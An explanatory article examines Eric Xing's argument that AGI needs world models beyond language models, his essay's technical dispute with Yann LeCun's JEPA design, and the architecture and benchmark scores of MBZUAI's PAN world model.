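# Eric Xing on world models and the path to artificial general intelligence

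## What a world model is, and why Xing thinks language models are not enough

Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, will require more than large language models (LLMs). Developers train LLMs mainly on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Xing thinks the missing part is a *world model*, a learned simulator that takes a state of the world and an action and predicts the next state.

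Xing is president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and co-founder and chief scientist of GenBio AI, a company developing simulations of living cells. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Toward Next Generation AI Systems Beyond Lingual Intelligence* (2025), he listed several language models that his university team had produced, including K2 and the Arabic-language Jais. The fullest statement of his position is the essay *Critiques of World Models* (July 2025), which he wrote with Mingkai Deng and Jinyu Hou, both of Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, and Zhiting Hu of MBZUAI and the University of California San Diego. Xing sometimes goes further than the essay when he speaks alone.

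### Choosing by simulation

The essay's definition fits on one line:

$$s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the world, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is the next state. The symbol $\sim$ means that $s'$ is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. Because a world model takes $a$ as an input, it can predict what would happen if somebody did $a$ or did something else instead, whereas a plain forecast, such as a weather forecast, only predicts what will probably happen.

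A simulator doesn't act on its own, so Xing and colleagues place it inside an *agent*, a system that acts in an environment to achieve a *goal*. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures how well a state meets the goal. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards discounted so that they count for less.

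Their example is a somewhat selfish person who sees somebody crying. He could follow a fixed rule (she is crying, and help stops crying, so he should help), or he could first imagine what might happen. If he helps, she may stop crying, or she may keep crying but be grateful, and he may end up tired.

The essay gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the choice. Suppose he values her no longer crying at 10 and her being only grateful at 4, and helping always subtracts 3 because it tires him. If he thinks help has a 60% chance of stopping the tears and a 40% chance of earning only gratitude, helping scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 3 = 4.6. If he walks past, there is a 20% chance that she stops crying anyway, which scores 2, so he helps. If he were already exhausted and helping subtracted 7, it would score only 0.6 and he would walk past, whereas the fixed rule would give the same answer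 in both cases.

For longer plans the agent feeds each predicted state back into the world model along with a further proposed action, and repeats this up to some horizon $T$. It then picks the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma_k\, r(g,s_k) + \gamma_T V(s_T)\right]$$

where $r(g, s_k)$ is the reward for goal $g$ in state $s_k$, $\gamma_k$ is the discount, $V(s_T)$ is the value of wherever the plan ends up, and the average runs over the futures that the world model generates. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a special case in which the rules of the game supply a perfect simulator for free.

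A robot has no such rulebook, and it can't see the true state of the world, only camera images and noisy sensor readings. An *encoder* turns those observations into a *latent state*, the model's compressed internal description of the world at one moment, which the essay calls a belief state. The simulation runs on this latent state. If the encoder drops the detail that determines the outcome, simulating more futures will not recover it.

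In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. An LLM might already meet that definition. Xing's is stricter because it requires a world model to predict what would happen if an agent took a given action.

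### What text leaves out

*For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (Currin, 2025) reports the case Xing made about language in a May 2025 lecture at Columbia University. He began by asking what LLMs can do rather than whether they are intelligent, a question he compared to asking whether a brilliant musician who struggles with mathematics is unintelligent. He said language describes some things badly, such as the viscosity of water or a streetscape in the detail an autonomous car needs. A cat is "probably smarter than an LLM", he said, because it has some understanding of space and time. Still, he predicted that LLMs will eventually give satisfactory answers to anything that language can describe.

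By April 2026 Xing was using swimming as an example. "People cannot learn how to swim by reading a book," he told The Washington Post, in an interview that MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026) recounts. A swimmer has to get into the water and feel it. Xing says a world model trains on images, sound, touch and other physical signals as well as text, which lets it simulate how the physics of a situation unfolds.

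The viscosity example is weak as it stands, because language can describe the viscosity of water. It is about one millipascal-second at room temperature, and any LLM can supply the figure. But text rarely records how water will pour from a particular jug at a particular tilt. The swimming and streetscape examples illustrate the same gap. The version of Xing's claim worth testing is that text contains plenty of facts about physics but very little moment-by-moment record of what followed a particular movement in a particular situation.

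AI has since written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs support Xing's concession, since people work in that subject entirely in words and symbols. But they fit badly with his remark in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from Davos in 2026, that an LLM resembles a good librarian and won't help with an unknown problem whose answer is not in one of the books.

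### Data, method and usefulness

Xing clearly believes that text lacks the needed data, which is one meaning of "LLMs are not enough." The phrase could also mean that next-token prediction is the wrong way to learn, or that LLMs are useless for building a general agent.

Even that claim is narrower than the swimming example suggests. In the essay, Xing and colleagues defend training on text against Yann LeCun, whose rival design leaves it out. They argue that video is mostly redundant despite its huge volume, while language compresses human experience, and that ideas such as justice or regret have no direct sensory equivalent. They expect a general agent to learn social reasoning, travel planning and cold-weather survival from language data, and to need video or bodily signals only for directly embodied skills, such as where to put a foot on a rock face.

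Four months earlier, in his Stanford abstract, Xing listed social reasoning and strategic planning among the things current LLMs do poorly. If the data for social reasoning is already in the text, missing data can't explain why LLMs are weak at it.

Xing and colleagues defend next-token prediction, the method LLMs use, and keep it in their own design. The method is *autoregressive*, meaning it produces a sequence step by step, with each step based on those before it. Critics object that small errors accumulate. Xing and colleagues answer that many real systems are chaotic, so no kind of model can predict them exactly, but coarser facts, such as whether water will spill, often stay predictable.

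Speaking for himself, Xing has been less settled about this. At Davos he told The Innovator that world models lack both training methods that go beyond reconstructing patterns and architectures that go beyond LLM-style transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Yet the essay's proposal includes an "enhanced LLM" and training by reconstruction. Taken at face value, the two positions don't match, though he may have meant only that reconstruction needs reinforcement learning (training by reward) on top, which the essay also recommends.

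LLMs still have a role in PAN, the architecture the essay proposes, which uses one at its top level for long-range planning and counterfactual reasoning. SimuRA, an earlier system by several of the same people, goes further and uses an LLM *as* the world model. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), SimuRA summarises the current state in ordinary language, simulates candidate actions, and scores the results before acting. On web-browsing tasks, this beat planning that simply generates the next step.

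### Do language models already contain world models?

The most serious objection to Xing is that an LLM may learn a world model without being explicitly trained to. Zhu shows how this could happen. An agent's history can be written as one long sequence of goal, observation, action, observation, action. A next-token predictor trained on such sequences has to learn a policy to predict the actions, and to predict the observations it has to learn $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next observation given the history and the action just taken. This is nearly Xing's formula, with the history in place of the state. Ordinary text is less neatly arranged, but it is full of people doing things and finding out what happens.

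*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to optimal performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to compute the environment's behavior from the actions the agent chooses when given many different goals. The original result assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't. The theorem supports Xing in that it makes world models unavoidable, but it also weakens his case, because it means nobody has to build one on purpose. It applies only to agents that are already general, though, and whether LLMs are general is the question at issue.

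*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs directly by asking them to predict the exact next state in text-based environments. With three worked examples and no extra training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77% right in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and 73% in SciWorld, a science simulation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored over 98% in both after fine-tuning on recorded interactions, but 79% on a simulated shopping site and 49% on a collection of software tools. The paper also tested longer plans by replaying in the real environment action sequences that agents had produced inside the fine-tuned model. In ALFWorld, these succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when acting there directly, and on the shopping site 67% as often. These are good results for implicit world models, but every environment consists of text, and Xing had already conceded the point for text.

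Evidence from images challenges Xing's view more strongly. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) built sets of nearly identical images on either side of a physical tipping point, such as a box a few millimetres short of or past the point where it falls off a table. In one version, the box moves in three equal steps, and only the middle step changes whether it falls. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, predicted in words what would happen next. It changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that changed the outcome and 15% of those that didn't. The model made many errors, but its answers clearly depended in part on the physical state shown in the images.

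In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms on 42 tasks, with no robot-specific fine-tuning of their own and no learned controller between the model and the arms. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same setup. The best of 40 publicly ranked robot policies scored 19.34%, though the comparison isn't quite even because the LLMs also received written descriptions of each task.

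The average hides a split that looks a lot like the one Xing described:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Stack blocks by verbal instruction | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

Pouring is about the closest benchmark task to Xing's viscosity example, and Astra does it badly. Astra is also very slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) needed 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total, for a 30-second run of locomotion. The simulated physics was paused while the model computed.

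So the objection holds against the broad claim but not the narrow one. Xing told the Post that image data lies outside what an LLM can cover, which is out of date for models like Astra that work from camera images. Contact, force and timing are still weak spots. It is unclear whether missing data is the reason, because Zhang and colleagues could not separate a lack of physical knowledge from poor perception or a clumsy control interface. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews work on LLMs and board games and concludes that, on some reasonable definitions of a world model, even accurate prediction does not by itself establish that a model has learned the right underlying structure.

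### Why a video generator is not a world model

Xing and colleagues describe a world model as "a sandbox for reasoning and thought-experiment". They think most of the field has wrongly made good-looking footage the goal when training on video to supply what text leaves out about the physical world. A generator such as OpenAI's Sora turns a prompt into one fixed clip. It has no explicit state and doesn't accept alternative actions, so an agent can't use it to compare two decisions. Xing repeated the point in *PAN*, the abstract of his talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where he contrasted long-term, goal-directed planning with short-horizon measures such as frame fidelity and motion realism.

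Later evidence backs him. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) cites a benchmark, WorldArena, that ranked models by video quality and by usefulness to an agent, and found that the two rankings differed. Luo and colleagues ran 11 video models on their tipping-point images, counting a pair as solved only if the model got both futures right. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, but the best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved only 18.3%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that produces the same outcome for both images scores zero, and unclear clips count as wrong. When the researchers put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right future when told what it was but could not reliably predict it.

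The essay's survey of existing systems applies the same standard. Its verdicts date from July 2025:

| Kind of system | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Genie 2, Muse, Oasis | One or two minutes of coherent play, within narrow game-like settings |
| 3D scenes | World Labs | Attractive but apparently static, without physics or other agents |
| Driving and robotics | GAIA-2, Cosmos | Impressive low-level physics, but closely bound to one domain's sensors, data and controls |
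| Video | Sora, Veo | Fixed clips with no choice of action |

The criticism of robotics models is the most out of date. Zhu describes how NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 translates the commands of different robot bodies into one shared latent space, so that a single backbone (the part that predicts the next latent state) can learn from all of them. This makes the model less dependent on one control scheme, but it doesn't address the criticism of driving systems such as GAIA-2. The criticism of game models is also partly out of date. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists Genie 3, the successor to Genie 2, among models that allow interactive simulation of physical environments. But staying coherent for hours is harder, and interactivity alone doesn't ensure it.

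World Labs is moving towards what the essay found missing. In July 2026 it announced its purchase of SceniX, and in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss using simulation to train robots. The acquisition shows intent, but it is not yet evidence of a working simulator.

The conclusion about video holds up best, and it now applies more widely than it first did. Two versions of Cosmos 3 were among the 11 models in the flip test, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the pairs on the simulated scenes. Accepting a robot's commands does not help much if the model can't predict from the picture whether the box is about to fall.

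## The mathematical and design arguments against LeCun's approach

Yann LeCun agrees with Xing that language models are not enough and that an agent needs a world model to plan with. LeCun is a Turing Award winner and a professor at New York University. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, and he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence. His design for a world model is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), and Xing and his co-authors direct most of their essay's technical argument against it.

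### How JEPA works

An encoder $h$ turns the current observation $o$ into a latent state. A predictor $f$ takes that state and an action $a$ and predicts the next latent state. To check the prediction, JEPA runs the encoder on the next observation $o'$ as well, and measures the distance between the two states. This distance is the *latent loss*:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert f(h(o),a) - h(o') \rVert$$

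The model never generates the next image. If a dashboard camera films a windy street, no model can predict how every leaf will move, and a driver doesn't need to know. In JEPA, the encoder can leave the leaves out of the latent state, so the predictor doesn't have to predict their motion. LeCun thinks most of what happens in a video is similarly unpredictable. He called predicting video "completely intractable" at Davos in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his view that generative models do "not work in the real world" because most of what happens there is unpredictable.

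Xing and colleagues keep the encoder and the predictor but add a decoder $g$, which turns the predicted state back into an observation. Their *generative loss* is the distance between that reconstruction and what really came next:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \lVert g(f(h(o),a)) - o' \rVert$$

They call this design generative latent prediction (GLP). They also attribute five claims to LeCun, citing his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and answer each one, some much better than others.

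### Data

LeCun bases his claim about data on comparing the about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes that a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes with the about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a modern LLM. For a child who is awake twelve hours a day, the visual input averages about 1.7 megabytes a second.

The two totals are almost equal, so the argument can't rest on the difference between them. It is striking, though, that one small child takes in about as much data in four years as the whole training text contains. In a public debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, reported by The Decoder, LeCun also stressed how inefficiently today's models use data compared with children.

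Xing and colleagues reply that bytes are the wrong measure because video is redundant and language is compressed. Text also records other people's discoveries and engineering failures, which nobody could work out from raw perception. They note that models trained on text can write software and solve Olympiad mathematics problems, whereas models trained only on vision and movement have been better suited to navigation and handling objects. In an interview transcribed on HackerNoon, the interviewer put nearly the same objection to LeCun, who called it a big debate among philosophers and cognitive scientists.

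A better reply is that repetition helps a learner. A model can predict the next frame only because it resembles the last one, and much of what people want a model to learn from video is regularities, such as that objects persist and unsupported things fall. Perfectly compressed data would look like noise and give the model no patterns to learn. But this argument for including video doesn't justify leaving out text. Xing and his co-authors want both, which is the stronger position on data.

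### Tokens or continuous states

LeCun wants the latent state to be a *continuous embedding*, a fixed-length list of real numbers. A planner can then improve an action in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the predicted error fastest. Xing and colleagues object that continuous signals are noisy, which makes reasoning on them brittle. People cope with the noise by sorting what they perceive into concepts, such as *dog* and *cat*. Xing and colleagues recommend discrete tokens for the same purpose, alongside continuous embeddings for fine detail.

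Theorem 1 is meant to address the worry that tokens are too coarse. For any bounded measurements and any precision $\epsilon$, however fine, there is a finite vocabulary, a maximum length and a coding scheme such that any two inputs further apart than $\epsilon$ get different codes.

Suppose a sensor reports six numbers in two groups of three, and we only need to know which of 100 intervals each number falls in. One scheme gives each group a single token, which requires a vocabulary of 100³, or 1,000,000, tokens and uses 2 tokens per reading. The other writes each number as two decimal digits, which requires only 10 symbols and uses 12 per reading. Both schemes can distinguish all 10¹² possible readings. With 1,000 intervals per number, the first scheme's vocabulary grows to a billion tokens, while the second scheme's readings grow from 12 digits to 18. Adding detail therefore takes far less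 growth in sequence length than in vocabulary size, which suits an LLM.

The theorem refutes the claim that tokens can't record a continuous world, but it proves little else. Anyone can write down a measurement to as many decimal places as they like, and a digital photograph already records light this way. The tokens in the proof are digits, so the theorem doesn't support the argument about concepts.

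It also doesn't show that a model could learn to predict the codes. In the ten-symbol scheme, the neighbouring intervals 49 and 50 differ in both digits, while 40 and 49 share a digit despite being nine intervals apart. A model would have to learn which codes represent nearby intervals, whereas a continuous state already represents how close two values are.

Theorem 1 also does not compare tokens with continuous states. Six real numbers would hold the sensor's reading exactly. Yet Xing and 13 co-authors cite the theorem in the revised paper on PAN, his institute's world model, for the claim that fixed-size continuous embeddings scale poorly as the world gets more complex. PAN itself predicts each next state as 256 continuous vectors.

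In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) treats LLMs as a special case of world models and asks whether the transformer extends to continuous states or whether those states require a new kind of component. Theorem 1 can't settle this question because it concerns storage, not learning.

### Step-by-step prediction

LeCun and other critics object that autoregressive models accumulate errors. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and nothing later repairs a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of still being correct after 100 steps.

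Xing and colleagues reply that JEPA is autoregressive too. To predict ten steps ahead, it applies $f$ ten times, each time to its own previous prediction, so errors can build up in the same way. They are right, and leaving out the decoder doesn't change this.

JEPA might reduce the error at each step, since a state that omits unpredictable detail, such as the motion of leaves, contains less to get wrong. In response, the essay tentatively suggests that such detail causes trouble because a fixed-size continuous state has to compress too much information, not because of the decoder, but it reports no experiment that separates the two explanations.

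Xing and his co-authors also argue that JEPA predicts a single next state without assigning probabilities. A car at a fork may go left or right, but a model limited to one answer has to predict one direction or something in between. This criticism applies to systems in the essay's survey such as V-JEPA 2, which Meta applied to a robot arm. But LeCun's 2022 paper also allows an extra input variable that selects among possible futures, so the criticism applies more to those systems than to JEPA as he proposed it.

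The two designs are closer in overall layout than the essay's tone suggests. GLP handles detailed perception on levels below its LLM planner, and LeCun also wants a hierarchy. His lower levels would make detailed short-term predictions, and his higher levels would make less detailed, longer-term ones. The main remaining differences are the LLM and the decoder.

### Collapse

A model can reach zero latent loss without learning anything. Suppose the encoder gives every observation the state 7 and the predictor always predicts 7. Every prediction is then correct, so the loss is zero. This failure is called *collapse*. Proposition 1 in the essay proves that such a solution always exists and that no other solution has a lower latent loss.

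The generative loss closes the loophole. If the data include two different next observations, say a ball on a table and a ball on the floor, a constant state gives the decoder only one picture to draw, and that picture must be wrong at least once. By Proposition 2, some other encoder and predictor will then do better. (The proof assumes a decoder that is able to draw both pictures.)

Proposition 1 is correct, but it applies to the latent loss on its own, and JEPA researchers add a *regulariser*, an extra term or constraint that stops the encoder from giving everything the same state. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this but object that regularisers are hard to tune and understand, which is an engineering problem that new engineering work can resolve.

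Four months later, *LeJEPA* (2025) partly answered this criticism. In it, Randall Balestriero and LeCun argued that latent states should form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Their regulariser checks the cloud's shape along many random directions, and it heavily penalises an encoder that collapses every observation to a single point. The method has one trade-off setting to tune, does without several earlier stabilising tricks, and trained stably across more than 60 network architectures. The revised PAN paper by Xing and his co-authors still lists sensitivity to such settings as a hidden drawback of latent objectives, but this objection is weaker against LeJEPA than against earlier systems.

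LeJEPA doesn't guarantee that the states contain the relevant information. An encoder could spread its states out neatly according to the colours of the parked cars and ignore the traffic light. Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee this for GLP either, because it rules out only a completely constant solution.

### The error in Theorem 2

Xing and his co-authors regard Theorem 2 as identifying a more fundamental limitation than collapse. It assumes an encoder and decoder that nearly undo each other, so that decoding a latent state and encoding the result gives back the original state to within a small error $\epsilon$. The theorem then states that

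$$L_{\text{latent}} \le L_{\text{gen}} + \epsilon$$

If this were true, a model that reconstructs observations well would also predict latent states well, but not necessarily the reverse. Xing and colleagues conclude that the latent loss is a loose surrogate for the generative loss and can fail to penalize mistakes that the generative loss would penalize.

As published in July 2025, the theorem is false. Let the encoder multiply by ten, $h(o) = 10o$, and let the decoder divide by ten, $g(s) = s/10$. The two undo each other exactly, so $\epsilon = 0$. Now suppose the model predicts the state 12 and the true next observation is 1:

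| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latent loss | 12 − 10 × 1 | 2 |
| Generative loss | 12/10 − 1 | 0.2 |
| Round-trip error | 10 × (12/10) − 12 | 0 |

The inequality would require 2 to be at most 0.2. Under the theorem, the two losses are also equal when the round trip is perfect and the decoder can produce every observation in the data. Both conditions hold here, but the losses differ by a factor of ten.

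One step of the proof is mistaken. Xing and his co-authors represent the predicted and true observations as bell curves with a spread of 1 and pass both through the encoder. They then apply the data processing inequality, a valid rule that processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. But they keep the spread at 1 after encoding, though the encoder can change it. For example, an encoder that multiplies by ten turns two curves of spread 1 with a gap of 0.2 between them into two curves of spread 10 with a gap of 2, which are no easier to tell apart.

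The repair is simple. Let $K$ be the most the encoder can stretch any distance, so that $\lVert h(x) - h(y) \rVert \le K \lVert x - y \rVert$ for all observations $x$ and $y$. Then

$$L_{\text{latent}} \le K\,L_{\text{gen}} + \epsilon$$

In the example, $K$ is 10 and the bound is exactly 2. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The distance from the predicted state to its round-trip version is at most $\epsilon$, and the distance from that version to the encoded true observation is at most $K$ times the generative loss.

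The third version of Xing and colleagues' essay keeps the false statement and its equality clause. The abstract of a later version, retitled *Critique of World Model*, is milder and replaces the promised critiques of "several schools of thoughts" with a survey of design tradeoffs. In the revised PAN paper, Xing and his co-authors still rely on Theorem 2, without the factor $K$. They also describe it backwards, as showing that the generative loss is a *lower* bound on the latent loss.

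The factor $K$ matters because a deep network can greatly stretch some distances, and when $K$ is large, even a small generative loss guarantees very little. It also undermines the argument that, because the latent loss is usually smaller, it misses things. Which loss is larger depends partly on the scale chosen for the latent states. If every latent state is multiplied by ten and the predictor and decoder are adjusted to match, the latent loss grows tenfold while the reconstructions stay the same.

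### Which details matter

A latent loss can miss something important, and Xing doesn't need Theorem 2 to show this. If the encoder drops the traffic light, a model can predict every latent state perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the light will be red. The same is true if the encoder drops the leaves, but LeCun counts that as a success because JEPA is designed to discard detail. Even the repaired theorem doesn't distinguish leaves from traffic lights, so it can't settle whether discarding detail is a good idea.

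The generative loss doesn't separate the leaves from the traffic light either. Suppose the leaves fill 100,000 pixels of an image and the traffic light fills 100. If every pixel counts equally, the leaves carry a thousand times as much weight, and a model with limited capacity may lower its loss more by modeling the leaves.

In the PAN paper, Xing and his co-authors answer that the decoder doesn't have to get every pixel right, because it is there to supply a training signal tied to real observations. PAN also works from a deliberately noisy version of the preceding video segment, which reduces the influence of incidental detail. French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?* describes reconstruction in GLP as a way of validating the model rather than its final goal. Xing and LeCun debated the two designs in person at a 2026 spring school in Benguerir, Morocco.

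This position is reasonable, but it weakens the original contrast. Designers who reduce the weight on incidental detail are also deciding what the model may ignore, so experiments are needed to show which method makes fewer bad omissions.

The survey *World Models* (2026) says that a world model must represent enough of the world for useful prediction and control, but need not reproduce it in full. That standard applies to both designs, though neither loss directly measures whether a model meets it. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that lower prediction error gives better control. If the paper is right, showing that one loss bounds the other wouldn't tell us which model an agent should use.

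### Planning or reinforcement learning

The last dispute is about how an agent should use a world model. LeCun favours *model-predictive control* (MPC), in which the agent simulates many short action sequences when it needs to act, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. He prefers it to reinforcement learning (RL), which he thinks takes too many trials.

Xing and colleagues object that MPC repeats its simulations at every step, which is slow in a fast-changing environment. It typically plans no more than 20 steps ahead because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly and the model's errors increase. It also has to propose whole sequences at once, so its first guesses are often little better than random. They prefer to let an agent practise inside the world model and learn a policy by RL. Practice in simulation requires no real trials, which answers LeCun's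 main complaint, and the trained policy can act quickly.

Researchers working with JEPA have since used hierarchical planning to address the horizon problem. In H-JEPA, the upper levels choose subgoals and the bottom level chooses movements, so no single search has to cover the whole journey in small steps. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) tested H-JEPA on 50 tasks in AntMaze, a simulated maze. Three runs with the same world model solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run, so the world model was good enough for nearly every task but the search was unreliable.

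Liu and colleagues then found that this happened because the planner exploited mistakes in the world model. H-JEPA's planner adjusts its actions step by step to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. Over the first 10 adjustments, the real error also fell, from 25.3 to 23.0. After that, the planner began finding actions that looked better in simulation but were no better in the maze. After 90 adjustments, the real error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. When the researchers used the model to pick the best of eight plans from this search, it chose correctly 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

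To fix this, they trained a separate network to propose sensible actions and used the world model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no further adjustment, the real error was 20.2, lower than the search had reached at any point they measured. Across navigation and manipulation tasks, the full method solved more tasks with much less computation.

Hierarchical planning can therefore reach further than the essay suggested, at least in simulated mazes. But Xing and his co-authors were right that crude proposals were a weakness. The remedy is close to what they recommend, in which a fast learned component suggests actions and a simulator checks them. However, the proposal network learned from recorded movements without reward, so its success is not evidence for RL.

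RL inside a world model has the same weakness as a long search. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom, and the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. The trick didn't work in the real game. The essay doesn't explain how an agent that practises on countless imagined worlds would avoid learning tricks like this.

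The two camps also agree more than their slogans suggest. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes training a fast policy to imitate the results of slow planning, and Xing and his co-authors allow MPC as one component of an agent. In planning tests of PAN, Xing's team used a method much closer to MPC than to RL, in which a separate AI agent proposes several actions, PAN simulates each one, and the agent picks the most promising.

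## How PAN was built and what its tests show

Xing and his co-authors ended their July 2025 essay by sketching a world model called PAN (Physical, Agentic and Nested). That November MBZUAI (2025) presented a working system with the same name and a year later released a successor, PAN 2. The first PAN leaves out much of the sketch, so good results from it support only part of Xing's case.

### The design on paper

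The sketch applies GLP at three levels. At the bottom, a *diffusion model* predicts fine detail in continuous signals such as pixels and sound. It generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In the middle, a next-token predictor works on discrete tokens that another network learned to extract from the same signals. At the top, an LLM makes long-range predictions in words. A learned switch combines the levels according to the task.

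Xing and colleagues use a mountaineering expedition as their example. If a climber considers buckling a carabiner to her harness, the top level might predict that she will be safely anchored, while the bottom level predicts how the rope will tighten. The model can leave out the texture of the snow when she plans a route and the map when she places a foot. The decoder would then reconstruct the whole experience, including sound, temperature and possibly pain.

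### One simulated step

The system MBZUAI built handles only video and text. For example, it might start from a picture of a kitchen and an instruction to put a bowl in the oven.

The encoder comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and turns the picture into continuous vectors. The backbone is the language part of the same model. It takes those vectors, the instruction and the history of earlier steps, laid out like a chat. It also takes 256 learned *query* vectors that act as blank slots for the answer. It outputs 256 continuous vectors, which are the predicted next latent state. A decoder adapted from Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, turns that state into the next chunk of video.

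PAN has to generate video of each step before it can simulate the next, because it encodes that video and adds the result to the predicted state. The essay's agent, by contrast, reasons mainly over latent states. PAN's decoder also receives the instruction and the preceding video directly, so information can reach the new video without passing through the 256 vectors.

The obvious way to join the chunks, starting each one from the last frame of the previous one, can make the motion jump between chunks because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Any flaw in that frame also carries over into everything that follows.

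PAN keeps two chunks in the decoder at once. Removing all the noise from a chunk takes 1,000 steps. When the earlier chunk has 500 steps left, the later one is still pure noise. After another 500 steps, the earlier chunk is finished and leaves the decoder, the later chunk has 500 steps left, and a new chunk of pure noise enters. Only the later chunk can draw on the other, because the agent may not have chosen the later action yet.

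The earlier chunk is still half noise while it guides the later one, so its broad layout and direction of motion carry over better than its incidental texture. This is the mechanism behind the reply to LeCun that a generative model needn't reproduce every leaf.

### What the training could teach

Xing and his co-authors built PAN's training data from public YouTube videos. They filtered out 83.9% of the clips, including lectures, screen recordings and footage with too little movement. That left 8 million pairs of video and text. The remaining clips total about 4,500 hours and average two seconds each.

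The text came from a vision-language model, which captioned what changes in each clip. In training, these captions serve as the actions. But a caption can describe results as well as actions. Given "He drops the glass and it shatters," a model can learn to draw the shattering without learning to predict it. The flip test showed the same gap in other video models.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* raises a related problem with inferring actions from human video instead of recording them. The data generally can't establish what a given action would cause, and any error in the inferred action becomes part of the prediction.

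The team trained PAN in two stages. In the first, it adapted the decoder to the sliding window, making five passes through the data on 960 NVIDIA H200 chips. In the second, it connected the decoder to the encoder and backbone and trained on the generative loss, stopping after one of five planned passes. The team froze the vision-language model during this second stage and trained only the query vectors and the decoder, though Xing and his co-authors call the stage joint training.

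PAN's use of a frozen encoder matters a lot for the argument with LeCun. The same paper says the generative loss continuously pushes the encoder to keep relevant information, because anything it drops shows up as reconstruction error. But training doesn't change a frozen encoder. If Qwen's encoder drops the traffic light, training PAN can't restore it to the encoder's output.

PAN doesn't test the argument about collapse either. Its encoder is frozen and gives different pictures different states whichever loss is used, so a latent loss wouldn't have caused collapse here. The useful experiment would be to train the same system twice, once with each loss, but the team doesn't report doing this.

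### The WR-Arena results

Most of the evidence for PAN comes from WR-Arena, a benchmark that Gao, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues present in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026). They designed it to test what a world model can be used for rather than how good its footage looks. Ten of the paper's 17 authors, including Xing, also co-wrote the PAN paper.

In the test of *action simulation fidelity*, GPT-4o generates sequences of actions for a starting picture, the world model simulates them, and a vision-language model checks whether the video followed the instructions. Some instructions direct an agent, such as a robot picking up a cup, and others change the surroundings, such as making it rain. PAN scored 70.3 on instructions for agents and 47.1 on changes to the surroundings, for 58.7 overall.

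Two other scores cover long simulations. *Transition smoothness* measures motion where one chunk meets the next, rewarding visible movement and penalising sudden changes of speed. *Simulation consistency* measures whether content and style stay stable over many steps.

| System | Agent actions | Changes to surroundings | Smoothness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 70.3 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 64.1 |
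| MiniMax | 72.3 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 57.2 |
| KLING | 51.0 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 59.2 |
| Gen-3 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 17.3 | 59.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 65.0 | 39.3 | 20.5 | 37.6 |

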